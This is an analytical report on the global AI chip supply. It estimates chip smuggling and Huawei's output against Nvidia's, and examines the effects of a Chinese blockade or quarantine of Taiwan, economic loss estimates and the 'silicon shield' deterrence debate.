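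To estimate from the buying end, the analysts multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Journalists had found roughly 70 to 100 dealers in 2024. The analysts allowed for about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer in a normal year and added a share for companies that get chips without dealers. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips. They then ran thousands of simulations with random values for each uncertain number and averaged the results of the two methods.

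The assumed detection rate matters most, and it is largely a guess, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) put the number smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000 chips, and an analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model of dealers, so their agreement is weak evidence. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found a consistent pattern of diversion in just six months of government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low. The lower half of Epoch AI's range therefore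 has better support than the upper half.

Smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, but it may have become harder since then. Fortune (2026) describes a growing number of prosecutions, and the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026.

Renting chips abroad leaves fewer traces than smuggling them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). Renting foreign chips was generally legal at the time. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post, puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is so wide because people outside the cloud companies know little about the total. Even the low estimate is about equal to the computing power that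 smugglers had brought into China. The United States could cut off access to rented chips at the start of a war, but smuggled chips would keep running.

### SMIC's processes without EUV

SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints its best chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. DUV light has a longer wavelength than EUV and cannot draw the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC splits the pattern for a layer across several masks and exposes the wafer once for each. This method, called multipatterning, works, but every extra exposure takes time, costs money and has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres.

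SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin processors, fits 224 million. Analysts describe N+3 as anything from 7 nm to 5 nm-class, so claims that SMIC is "stuck at 7 nm" and that it has reached 5 nm can refer to much the same technology. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20 percent denser than N+3. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

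SMIC's 5 nm-class process also costs an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and reportedly has about a third of the yield, according to the Asia Society. Defects reduce the yield of AI processors especially, because their dies are large. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working dies is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, but at the same defect density only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would.

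Huawei seems to have responded to this by making its dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. With the defect density from the example, the formula gives a yield of about 18 percent for the larger die and 35 percent for the smaller. SMIC's real yields may be better or worse, but the smaller die would still have the higher yield. The smaller dies also make the processor less powerful. The 950 has roughly half the 8-bit performance of an H100, while the 910C had about three-quarters of an H100's performance on paper.

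Nvidia's current B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's 950 at the low-precision arithmetic that AI models increasingly use, and Epoch AI expects the difference to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. But at an assumed price of $20,000, the version of the 950 with the fastest memory moves as much data per dollar as a B300, which matters when memory speed limits how fast a model runs.

Huawei also tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its new system links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. But data travelling between distant parts of the system has to share connections, so programmers need to keep the heaviest traffic local, and Huawei's software makes this difficult. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend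 chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

### Memory, the tightest limit

Huawei's output in 2026 depends even more on HBM than on SMIC. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls took effect, but Huawei will probably have used up its share by the end of the year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in volume, and XMC makes much less.

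Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production by working out how many processors each source of memory could support.

| Processor | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

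Only about one in six of the 1.5 million processors has Chinese HBM, and half have no HBM. Huawei intends the 950PR for the stage when a model processes the user's request, because this takes more arithmetic and less memory traffic than generating the answer.

Epoch AI then converted the processors into H100-equivalents. Huawei's 1.5 million processors equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's expected 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or 6 percent at the high end of the estimate. McGuire reached 4 percent in late 2025 with deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output, and the Hudson Institute cites figures that imply 1 to 2 percent. McGuire and Hudson both argue for strict controls, and low estimates of Huawei's output support their case, but even the highest estimate of 6 percent leaves Huawei far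 behind Nvidia.

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. It started from forecasts that CXMT would devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of that year, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. It then allowed for yields and a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a processor, and assumed that Huawei would get 65 percent of CXMT's supply, with the rest going to other Chinese chip designers.

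The 4 percent estimate for 2026 can't be compared directly with the 1 percent estimate for 2028, because it includes the stockpile, smuggled memory and the 750,000 processors without HBM, which the 2028 estimate leaves out. If only processors with Chinese HBM are counted, Huawei's output would rise from about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1 percent in 2028. Huawei would do better than 1 percent if it kept making large numbers of processors with slower memory, but its published plans don't show it doing so after 2026.

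Smuggling in more HBM would not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. In 2028 Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, and its processors would deliver about 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have about as much HBM as Nvidia, but its weaker processors would still limit it to around 11 percent of Nvidia's total computing power. The memory alone would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

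Comparing two companies leaves out Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers. Including every designer would probably not improve China's relative position, because TSMC also makes large numbers of AI processors designed by Google, Amazon and AMD.

### Ascend chips in use

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what these quantities mean in practice. Cottier and Bye studied it for Epoch AI using satellite images. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and type of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the machines inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and water vapour over the cooling towers showed that three of them were running.

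The images do not show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimate that there are about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. About 32,000 of Nvidia's B300s would match Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

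Other evidence is more favourable to Huawei. Its processor output nearly doubled from an estimated 800,000 in 2025. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell its processors abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Strong demand suggests that Chinese companies find the chips useful, but these companies also have few alternatives. Managers at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly about limited access to advanced chips.

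DeepSeek now appears willing to try Ascend chips again. It plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip is equivalent to half an H100, so they would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Horinger has now. They would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

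Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If the processors were similar to the 910C, the cluster had the nominal computing power of about 38,000 H100s. The harder part would have been keeping so many chips working together for weeks, which DeepSeek failed to do in an earlier attempt. If Meituan's claim is accurate, Huawei and its competitors have made real progress with software, which would let China get more computing power from each chip but would not greatly increase its supply of chips.

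### What catching up would take

China would need much more memory and much better processors at the same time. CXMT could plausibly increase its HBM capacity tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030. Epoch AI also considered a more optimistic case, in which Chinese memory makers together increase their HBM capacity eighteenfold. In that case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Chinese HBM, which is about two generations behind, would also have to improve, and SMIC would have to supply far more working dies.

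Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding for better processors. The technique stacks one layer of logic on top of another, so that SMIC can fit more transistors into the same area without printing them smaller. Huawei is trying it first in phones, and reports that its 2026 phone chip has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41 percent less power. The company hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. China has long experience in packaging, and American controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers.

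An AI processor is much harder to stack than a phone chip. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an AI processor uses hundreds, so the heat is harder to remove. Yield is an even bigger problem, because both layers have to work. With Epoch AI's example figures, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid wasting good ones, but SMIC would still have to make many dies for each one that worked. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend processor until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack 1.6 nm-class logic.

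Huawei's software could improve sooner. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies keep finding its faults, and Chinese companies could do the same for Huawei now that they have to use its chips. A Chinese EUV machine would help most in the long run because it would remove the limit on SMIC's processes, but China would still need years after building one to reach high-volume production. Without such a breakthrough, Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 as long as TSMC can keep making Nvidia's processors.

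## Cutting off chip supply without an invasion, and what it would cost

A blockade would stop Taiwan's chip exports without damaging the fabs. A quarantine could let the exports continue at first but put Beijing in a position to stop them later.

### How inspections or a blockade would work

Chips are light and valuable, so they mostly leave Taiwan by air, while gas and coal arrive by sea. If China closed only the ports, finished chips could still be flown out for some weeks, until the fabs ran short of power or materials. To stop exports at once, China would have to close the airspace too.

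China might begin a quarantine by announcing that its customs law applies around the island. In a February 2026 study, Bloomberg Economics expected the coast guard and maritime militia (fishing and merchant vessels under military direction) to carry out inspections, with the navy close by. Airlines might have to declare their cargo or land in China first. Inspectors could then let finished chips out but hold back a shipment of photoresist.

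Whether a cutoff is legally labeled a blockade or a quarantine affects how other governments respond. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade, unlike a quarantine, is an act of war under international law. Since Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, it could describe even heavily military measures as a domestic matter.

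China has practised for both. Its "Justice Mission 2025" exercise in December 2025 used 14 coast guard vessels and 18 warships to simulate a blockade of Taiwan's main port cities. Weeks later, thousands of Chinese fishing boats formed barriers more than 200 miles long in the East China Sea, and cargo ships had to zigzag through them. Powell (2026) argues in *What If the Quarantine of Taiwan Has Already Begun?* that Beijing will never announce a start date and that the quarantine has been growing for years. That would make it harder for Washington to decide when to respond.

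Fabs keep only small stocks of materials, so a long interruption in supply would stop them. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in March that Qatar processes a third of Taiwan's helium, which fabs use for cooling, and that the sulfur for their cleaning acid comes from oil and gas refining. Fuel is a bigger weakness because a shortage would affect every fab and most of their local suppliers at once.

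### Taiwan's fuel reserves

Taiwan imports 96 to 98 percent of its energy. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) generated 48 percent of its electricity in 2025, according to Ifri's *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), or about 43 percent according to the Taipei Times (May 2026). LNG is hard to store because it has to stay at about minus 160 degrees Celsius. All three of Taiwan's import terminals are on the west coast, facing China.

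| Fuel | Share of electricity | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 43 to 48 percent | 10 to 11 days, with a legal minimum of 14 days from 2027 |
| Coal | 30 to 35 percent | 40 days to seven weeks |
| Oil | A few percent | About 150 days |

The coal reserve matters more than the oil reserve, which is mostly useful for transport. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* gives the lower figure of 40 days, and the Taipei Times gives seven weeks.

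The war in Iran tested Taiwan's gas supply in 2026. The fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz and shut down exports from Qatar, which had provided 34 percent of Taiwan's LNG, or about 16 percent of its electricity. Yet in May, more than two months into the war, the government reported no shortages of electricity and said it had secured enough gas through September, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). Taiwan can evidently replace a large supplier if it can buy gas elsewhere and ships can still reach its ports. A blockade would keep those ships out, so buying from more countries would not help. Taiwan plans to raise the American share of its LNG from about 10 percent in 2025 to 25 percent by 2029. This mainly protects it against pressure on Qatar or Australia, though Beijing might hesitate longer before stopping an American cargo.

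### How long the fabs and their customers could last

TSMC uses almost 10 percent of Taiwan's electricity, and all electronics manufacturing uses nearly a quarter, according to the Atlantic Council. If nothing got through and the gas ran out after about ten days, the island would have roughly half its normal power. TSMC would then need a fifth of what was left, which the government could supply by cutting off other users. Oxford Economics' *Silicon’s Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) predicts that the authorities would protect the fabs this way at first, because they have historically favoured strategic industries when power was short. But TSMC cannot work for long without its local suppliers, and keeping all electronics manufacturing running would take about half of the remaining power.

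The situation would become much worse once the coal ran out. CSIS calculated that without any imports, electricity would fall to 20 percent of normal in the ninth week, only enough for emergency services. TSMC alone would need half of that. Defense News reported that all manufacturing would stop at that level (*A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns*, 2025).

Experts disagree about how long Taiwan could hold out. In Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On*, an adviser to an opposition lawmaker said there was "no way" it would survive a month, while another expert expected reserves to last at least 40 days. Much depends on how early the government starts rationing. CSIS found that if Taiwan built up its stocks and made other preparations, it would still have 80 percent of its electricity in week eight.

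With today's reserves, a complete blockade would probably stop most chip production within one or two months. Useful output would fall even sooner than one would expect from the electricity figures, because each wafer takes about three months to make. A fab that ran for seven weeks would finish only wafers it had started before the blockade. The rest would be left unfinished, and a sudden power failure might ruin many of them.

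Customers also have few chips in reserve. Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks, after which factories that use chips would slow down around the world. If the fabs survived but stood idle, exports might take months to resume after the blockade ended.

### Freymann's argument about escalation

A complete blockade would at least force other governments to react. Eyck Freymann (2026) argues in *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, a Foreign Affairs article, that Washington is less prepared for gradual pressure. In his scenario, Chinese coast guard ships begin "routine customs inspections". Airlines and shipping companies comply almost immediately because they don't want to lose their ships and aircraft, and insurers wouldn't cover them if they resisted. Soon nearly everything going to or from Taiwan has to stop first in Fujian, the Chinese province across the strait.

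Under the inspections, Beijing lets food, fuel and AI chips through but blocks weapons, parts that could go into weapons, and American military advisers. TSMC's engineers and their families may find it hard to leave. Because no supply chain has broken, Freymann writes, "the burden of escalation is now on the United States". If Washington accepts the inspections, Taiwan gradually loses the means to defend itself, and Beijing can stop the chips whenever it likes. If Washington resists, it risks causing the economic shock that Beijing has so far avoided.

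Freymann thinks fear of that shock could paralyse Washington before any trade stopped. Insurers might suspend cover and investors might sell technology shares at the first hint of trouble. He cites the Trump administration's retreat from its "Liberation Day" tariffs in April 2025, after bond prices fell, as evidence that American governments cannot carry out sudden economic threats. Flying out the nearly one million foreigners who are in Taiwan at any time would take at least a week and probably more than a month. Announcing the evacuation might convince markets that war was coming and Taiwan that its friends were leaving.

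He recommends agreeing on a response with allies in advance. Under this plan, which he calls "avalanche decoupling", they would raise tariffs or tighten quotas step by step until they no longer depended on particular Chinese goods, rather than threatening to end trade with China overnight.

The scenario is weakest on Taiwan's own role. Freymann is probably right that private carriers would comply, but Taiwan could order its own ships not to stop in Fujian, or escort them home. China would then have to seize the ships or let them pass, which would put some of the burden of escalation back on Beijing. Washington may also have more freedom than he allows. A critical review of his book in Responsible Statecraft argues that he treats the Taiwan Relations Act as an almost automatic trigger for action, when its drafters left the choice to the president and Congress. If the review is right, Washington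 could accept some inspections for a time and still resist later, although each week of acceptance would make resistance harder to justify.

### What happened in the exercises

Several American think tanks have run exercises on this kind of pressure. In 2022, CNAS published an early one about Chinese coercion of Taiwan's chip industry, *When the Chips Are Down*. RAND then brought together officials from the executive branch and Congress with representatives of industries that use chips. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes two scenarios from that exercise, both of which began with a Chinese quarantine.

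In the first, Taiwan accepted unification and the fabs kept working under Chinese control. The company representatives wanted to keep buying from the fabs and worried more about hasty restrictions from Washington than about Chinese ownership. The officials wanted immediate action to protect American designs and limit Chinese influence, but nothing they proposed would have reduced the dependence soon.

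In the second scenario, Taiwan resisted and the supply of the best chips almost disappeared. Officials and companies now agreed that the government should decide who got the remaining chips. Beyond that, they could either abandon Taiwan so that production resumed under Chinese control, or support the island and accept an economic depression. Martin and colleagues concluded that there were generally no good short-term options.

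That conclusion depends partly on the exercise's rules, which excluded military action and so left the players no way to break the quarantine. The exercise gives better evidence of how prepared people were in 2022. Most players did not know how dependent the economy was on Taiwan or how long new fabs would take to build, and they first asked for more analysis. Officials have presumably learned a good deal since then.

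*Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen, 2025) reports on a later game about energy, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, ran with a Taiwanese university centre. Five teams played China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and a group of other partners. In the first scenario, the China team spread rumours of blackouts, tampered with the grid's control systems, sent coast guard patrols and persuaded Qatar to delay some LNG deliveries. It did not stop any tankers by force.

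No team challenged China directly. The American team offered replacement gas, which its members thought they could divert within 24 to 72 hours, but asked for Taiwanese investment in return. The Taiwan team told important customers that chips might run short, which could have brought help sooner but risked Taiwan's reputation as a reliable supplier. Singleton and colleagues warn that if China cut LNG deliveries to a trickle, the grid would lose half its capacity and the government would eventually have to choose between powering homes and hospitals and powering chip factories.

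*Lights Out?*, a CSIS report by Cancian and Heginbotham, examines the military side in much more detail. It describes 26 war games set in 2028. The organisers fixed how far each side would go in most of the games and let the players decide in five. China's options ranged from boarding merchant ships to attacking American bases in Japan, and the United States could stay out, escort convoys or strike the Chinese mainland. Each turn represented a week. The organisers calculated which ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity supply.

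In one war game, China attacked ships near Taiwan while American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys. Commercial ships would go no further than Japan, so they unloaded there. American and Taiwanese ships then carried the cargo along the Japanese island chain and raced to Taiwan. Taiwan's electricity fell to 35 percent of normal before the convoys restored it over the 20 weeks of the game. The United States and Taiwan lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and both sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

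In the games, Taiwan could not withstand China alone, and nearly every blockade caused casualties. Some of the games in which players made their own decisions turned into large wars, while others ended in a compromise. Convoys helped much less if China bombed the power grid. Cancian and Heginbotham conclude that a blockade would bring significant losses and risks for Beijing, which weakens the idea that it is a safe alternative to invasion. Jennifer Kavanagh, of the think tank Defense Priorities, pointed out at the launch that a blockade would be hard for Washington too, because countries whose ships could take a longer route might not join in.

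None of these exercises can be used to estimate how likely a blockade is or predict what Xi Jinping would do in one. The people playing the Chinese leadership were guessing at its motives, and they did not have to live with the results. Games are better for finding gaps in plans, such as a shortage of LNG carriers that would sail into a war zone. The CSIS games also show which conditions matter, because the organisers changed them one at a time. Their fuel figures are more dependable than their accounts of political decisions, since coal stocks run down at much the same rate whoever is playing. The games tracked electricity and cargo but not chip output, so they don't show how many chips a partly successful convoy system would save.

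### How a chip shortage becomes lost output

Economists usually estimate the cost of a cut-off with an input-output model, which starts from a table of how much each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose a country's carmakers sell $100 billion of cars a year. They spend $2 billion on imported chips and $30 billion on domestic steel. The remaining $68 billion is wages and profits, which count towards GDP. Half of the steelmakers' revenue is also wages and profits, and the other half pays for imported ore and fuel.

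Now the supply of chips falls by half, and no car can leave the factory without them. Carmakers lose $50 billion of sales, of which $34 billion would have been wages and profits. They also buy $15 billion less steel, which costs the steel industry $7.5 billion in wages and profits. Losing $1 billion worth of chips has reduced GDP by $41.5 billion.

A full model does the same for dozens of industries with the equation x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where d lists what final buyers purchase, A lists the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix, and x lists the total output required of each industry. The inverse adds up every round of purchases, including those by the steelmakers' suppliers and by the suppliers of those suppliers.

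The result depends heavily on the assumption that car production falls as much as chip supply. If carmakers could redesign some parts and save the scarce chips for their most profitable models, output might fall by only 20 percent, and the loss in the example would be $16.6 billion. At least part of the assumption is supported by what happened in 2021, when a shortage of ordinary chips, most of them cheap, was expected to cost carmakers $210 billion in revenue, according to a news report that Martin and colleagues cite.

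### Estimates of the loss

Bloomberg Economics makes the strict assumption that production falls in line with the supply of chips, because it treats them as a "golden screw", or indispensable part. It estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of older ones. In its blockade scenario, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics therefore drops by 60 percent, and output of cars and home electronics by 30 percent.

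The war case assumes that the United States and China fight, stop all trade with each other and disrupt shipping across East Asia. China also stops exporting its older chips. Production outside China then falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and 65 percent in the other industries that use chips. The model adds a shock to financial markets and, in the blockade case, tariffs of 50 percent between the two countries. To avoid counting the same loss twice, it keeps only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock for each industry.

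| Fall in GDP in the first year | US-China war | Blockade | Heightened tensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% | Not given |

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year. South Korea would lose 23 percent of its GDP and Japan 14.7 percent, both larger shares than China or the United States would lose. Of its scenarios, Bloomberg Economics considers heightened tensions the most likely and a total blockade unlikely.

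By a rough calculation, missing chips directly account for only part of the estimated loss from a blockade. Industries that use chips as direct inputs produce 5.3 percent of world output (the match with the estimated total loss is a coincidence). If they cut production by 30 to 60 percent, world output would fall by 1.6 to 3.2 percent. The rest of the loss must come from their suppliers, the tariffs and the financial shock, which are harder to estimate.

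Bloomberg Economics' estimate of a 12.5 percent loss for Taiwan under a blockade looks too low. It assumes for simplicity that the blockade lasts a year, though Bloomberg expects a real one to end much sooner, and a year without fuel imports would close most of Taiwan's industry. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimated in Vision of Humanity that a blockade would shrink Taiwan's economy by nearly 40 percent. But it put the world's loss at 2.8 percent, or $2.7 trillion, about half of Bloomberg's estimate.

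American losses could be larger than estimated. Bloomberg Economics leaves out a Chinese ban on critical minerals and magnets, and says its model may understate a crash in AI shares. The 62 percent figure covers a wide range of advanced chips, and the loss of new AI processors would be closer to 90 percent. However, companies might reduce the losses by using stockpiles and finding substitutes. In the extreme case where every industry that depends on chips stopped, the loss in a war would exceed 15 percent of world output.

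Other estimates vary widely. Rhodium Group's 2022 estimate of more than $2 trillion for a blockade is now largely outdated. A study commissioned that year by the American chip industry's trade association put the loss at 11 percent of output for the United States and 16 percent for China, according to a New York Times report relayed by Finviz. These estimates are imprecise because nobody can test them against a comparable event, but they suggest that a long blockade would cost trillions of dollars and a war would cost more.

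The cost of a quarantine that let chips through is harder to estimate. In Bloomberg's closest scenario, heightened tensions, the United States loses only 0.2 percent of GDP. But Freymann expects investors to panic well before supplies stop, and if he is right, that figure is far too low.

### Which country is more exposed

In all of these estimates, China would lose a larger share of its output than the United States. Epoch AI also estimated, in work published in October 2026, that China's economy relies on chips 2.7 times as heavily as the American economy, counting chips inside parts that companies buy from others. Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables and modelled both a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the American and Chinese supply chains. China's figure is plausibly higher because manufacturing, especially electronics, is a bigger part of its economy.

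Counting indirect purchases is important because chips from Taiwan can reach American buyers inside goods from third countries, such as a computer assembled in Mexico. *Hidden Exposure* (2023), a paper for the Brookings Institution, found that American manufacturers rely far more on China than standard trade figures suggest, because goods from third countries contain Chinese parts.

In Bloomberg's blockade case, China loses 8.9 percent of its economy and the United States loses 3.2 percent, a ratio of 2.8, which is almost the same as Epoch AI's. The match is weak confirmation, because both methods use input-output tables and Bloomberg's losses include tariffs and financial shocks. In Bloomberg's war case the ratio falls to 1.7, because the fighting and the end of trade hurt both countries in ways that have little to do with chips. These ratios compare shares of each economy, and China's economy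 is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, so in dollars its loss in the blockade case would be less than twice the American one.

Rabobank's *Network effects of a shock to the semiconductor industry* had to combine computers, electrical equipment and machinery because the OECD's widely used tables have no separate industry for semiconductors. A newer OECD data set, described in *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, does separate them. But tables in dollars don't show whether a missing chip has a substitute, and they count a dollar's worth of phone chips the same as a dollar's worth of AI processors. China's greater exposure in phones and computers is therefore weak evidence about which country would lose more AI computing power.

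Martin and colleagues thought the outcome might depend more on how long China could endure a worldwide slump than on how quickly it could build new fabs. Freymann notes that Beijing has been preparing for such a slump with capital controls, strategic reserves and alternative payment systems. China could therefore lose a larger share of its output and still hold out longer, though it has never tested those preparations against a shock of this size.

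## Does Taiwan's chip industry deter an attack?

A war over Taiwan might cost China about a tenth of its output in the first year, and a blockade nearly as much. People who believe in the silicon shield think losses on this scale help keep the peace. They usually combine two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that China would hold back to spare its own economy, and that the United States would fight to protect its supply of chips.

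### Addison's silicon shield

Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong who had edited an electronics magazine, popularized the phrase "silicon shield". Addison (2000) argued in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* that an attack would interrupt the world's supply of computer hardware, wipe trillions of dollars off technology shares and badly hurt American companies such as IBM and Dell. He thought China's president, Jiang Zemin, must know this, because Jiang had trained as an engineer and served as minister of electronics.

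Addison also expected an American response. In 1996, when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait to intimidate voters, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. He took this as a sign that it would not let anyone disrupt the island's exports. He compared Taiwan with Kuwait, which an American-led coalition freed from Iraqi occupation in 1991. In his view, the coalition acted mainly to protect the supply of oil.

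TSMC was only one of the companies Addison named, next to computer makers such as Acer and Quanta. In *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield*, Addison (2022) recalled that Taiwan made 90 percent of the world's IT products at the time, but his original article ranked Taiwan third, behind the United States and Japan, which seems much more likely. By 2009, when he made a documentary about the idea, Taiwanese companies had moved much of their laptop and phone production to China, and his main argument was now that China would hurt itself by attacking. He reached the same conclusion for a different reason, which is some ground for suspicion, though each argument may have been right for its time.

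Chih-Yuan Lu, a Taiwanese chip executive interviewed for the documentary, saw a danger in owning something so valuable. He compared the industry to jade in the pocket of someone who cannot defend himself: "there are many robbers who will target you."

### Would China's losses hold it back?

China's losses would deter an attack only if the attack interrupted the supply of chips and the interruption hurt China badly. China's leaders would also have to foresee the damage and believe it outweighed what they would gain by attacking.

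An invasion or a full blockade would almost certainly interrupt the supply of chips. A quarantine might not, so the silicon shield gives Taiwan little protection against the kind of gradual pressure Freymann describes. War doesn't always end trade. *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, in Foreign Affairs, points out that Russian gas flowed through Ukrainian pipelines for nearly three years after the 2022 invasion. But a fab is much harder to keep running than a pipeline because it depends on hundreds of inputs and thousands of skilled staff.

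The damage to China would be severe, though it would affect phones and computers more than AI, because export controls have already cut off much of China's supply of AI chips.

China's leaders seem to understand how much their country depends on Taiwan's chips. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022, China responded with missile launches and large exercises, but its trade sanctions fell mostly on farm products. Christensen (2023) argues in *Mutually Assured Disruption* that this fits a pattern in which Beijing punishes Taiwan by refusing its fruit and soft drinks, because Chinese manufacturers need the electronics and telecommunications goods that make up about 70 percent of Taiwan's exports to the mainland. This is good evidence that Beijing protects its chip supply when it chooses a minor sanction, but much weaker evidence of how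 it would decide on a war.

Some Chinese writers see the fabs as a prize. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, cites the economist Chen Wenling, who called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC, and the columnist Chen Feng, who described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible "springboard" for the Chinese economy. Neither makes policy, and McKinney doesn't treat their remarks as decisive, but the remarks show that some people in China think about the fabs when weighing what China would gain and lose from a war.

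Whether the losses would outweigh the gains is much harder to judge. David Sacks, an Asia specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (not the investor of the same name who advised President Trump on AI), doubts that they would. In the council's 2023 article *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, he observes that China wanted unification long before Taiwan had a chip industry. He expects that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, also dismissed the silicon shield in 2023, according to the Taipei Times.

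The summary above Sacks's article goes further than his text by denying that American reliance on the chips makes war less likely. Sacks himself calls Taiwan's dominance a brake on hostilities because it makes the consequences of using force more severe. This could do a good deal to deter Beijing if it were free to choose when to act, but would do much less if Beijing believed it was about to lose Taiwan for good.

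The historical evidence is inconclusive. Christensen thinks economic ties are one reason the Taiwan Strait has seen no serious fighting since 1958, but concedes that this is hard to prove. Taiwan founded TSMC only in 1987, so something else must have kept the peace for the first three decades. China's navy was weak for most of that time, and the United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan until 1979.

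### What China expects to get in peace and after a war

A little notation helps here. Let P be the value to China of the chips it expects to get from Taiwan if it keeps the peace, and W the value of those it expects to get if it attacks. The chips discourage an attack only by the difference between the two. Let G be what Beijing thinks it would gain from an attack, allowing for the chance of failure, and C all the other costs, such as casualties and sanctions. A leader who weighed these coldly would attack only if

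G − C > P − W

No leader calculates like this, but the formula separates several arguments that people often mix up. Sacks believes that G could become so large in a crisis that the chips would hardly matter. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, worries that P could fall.

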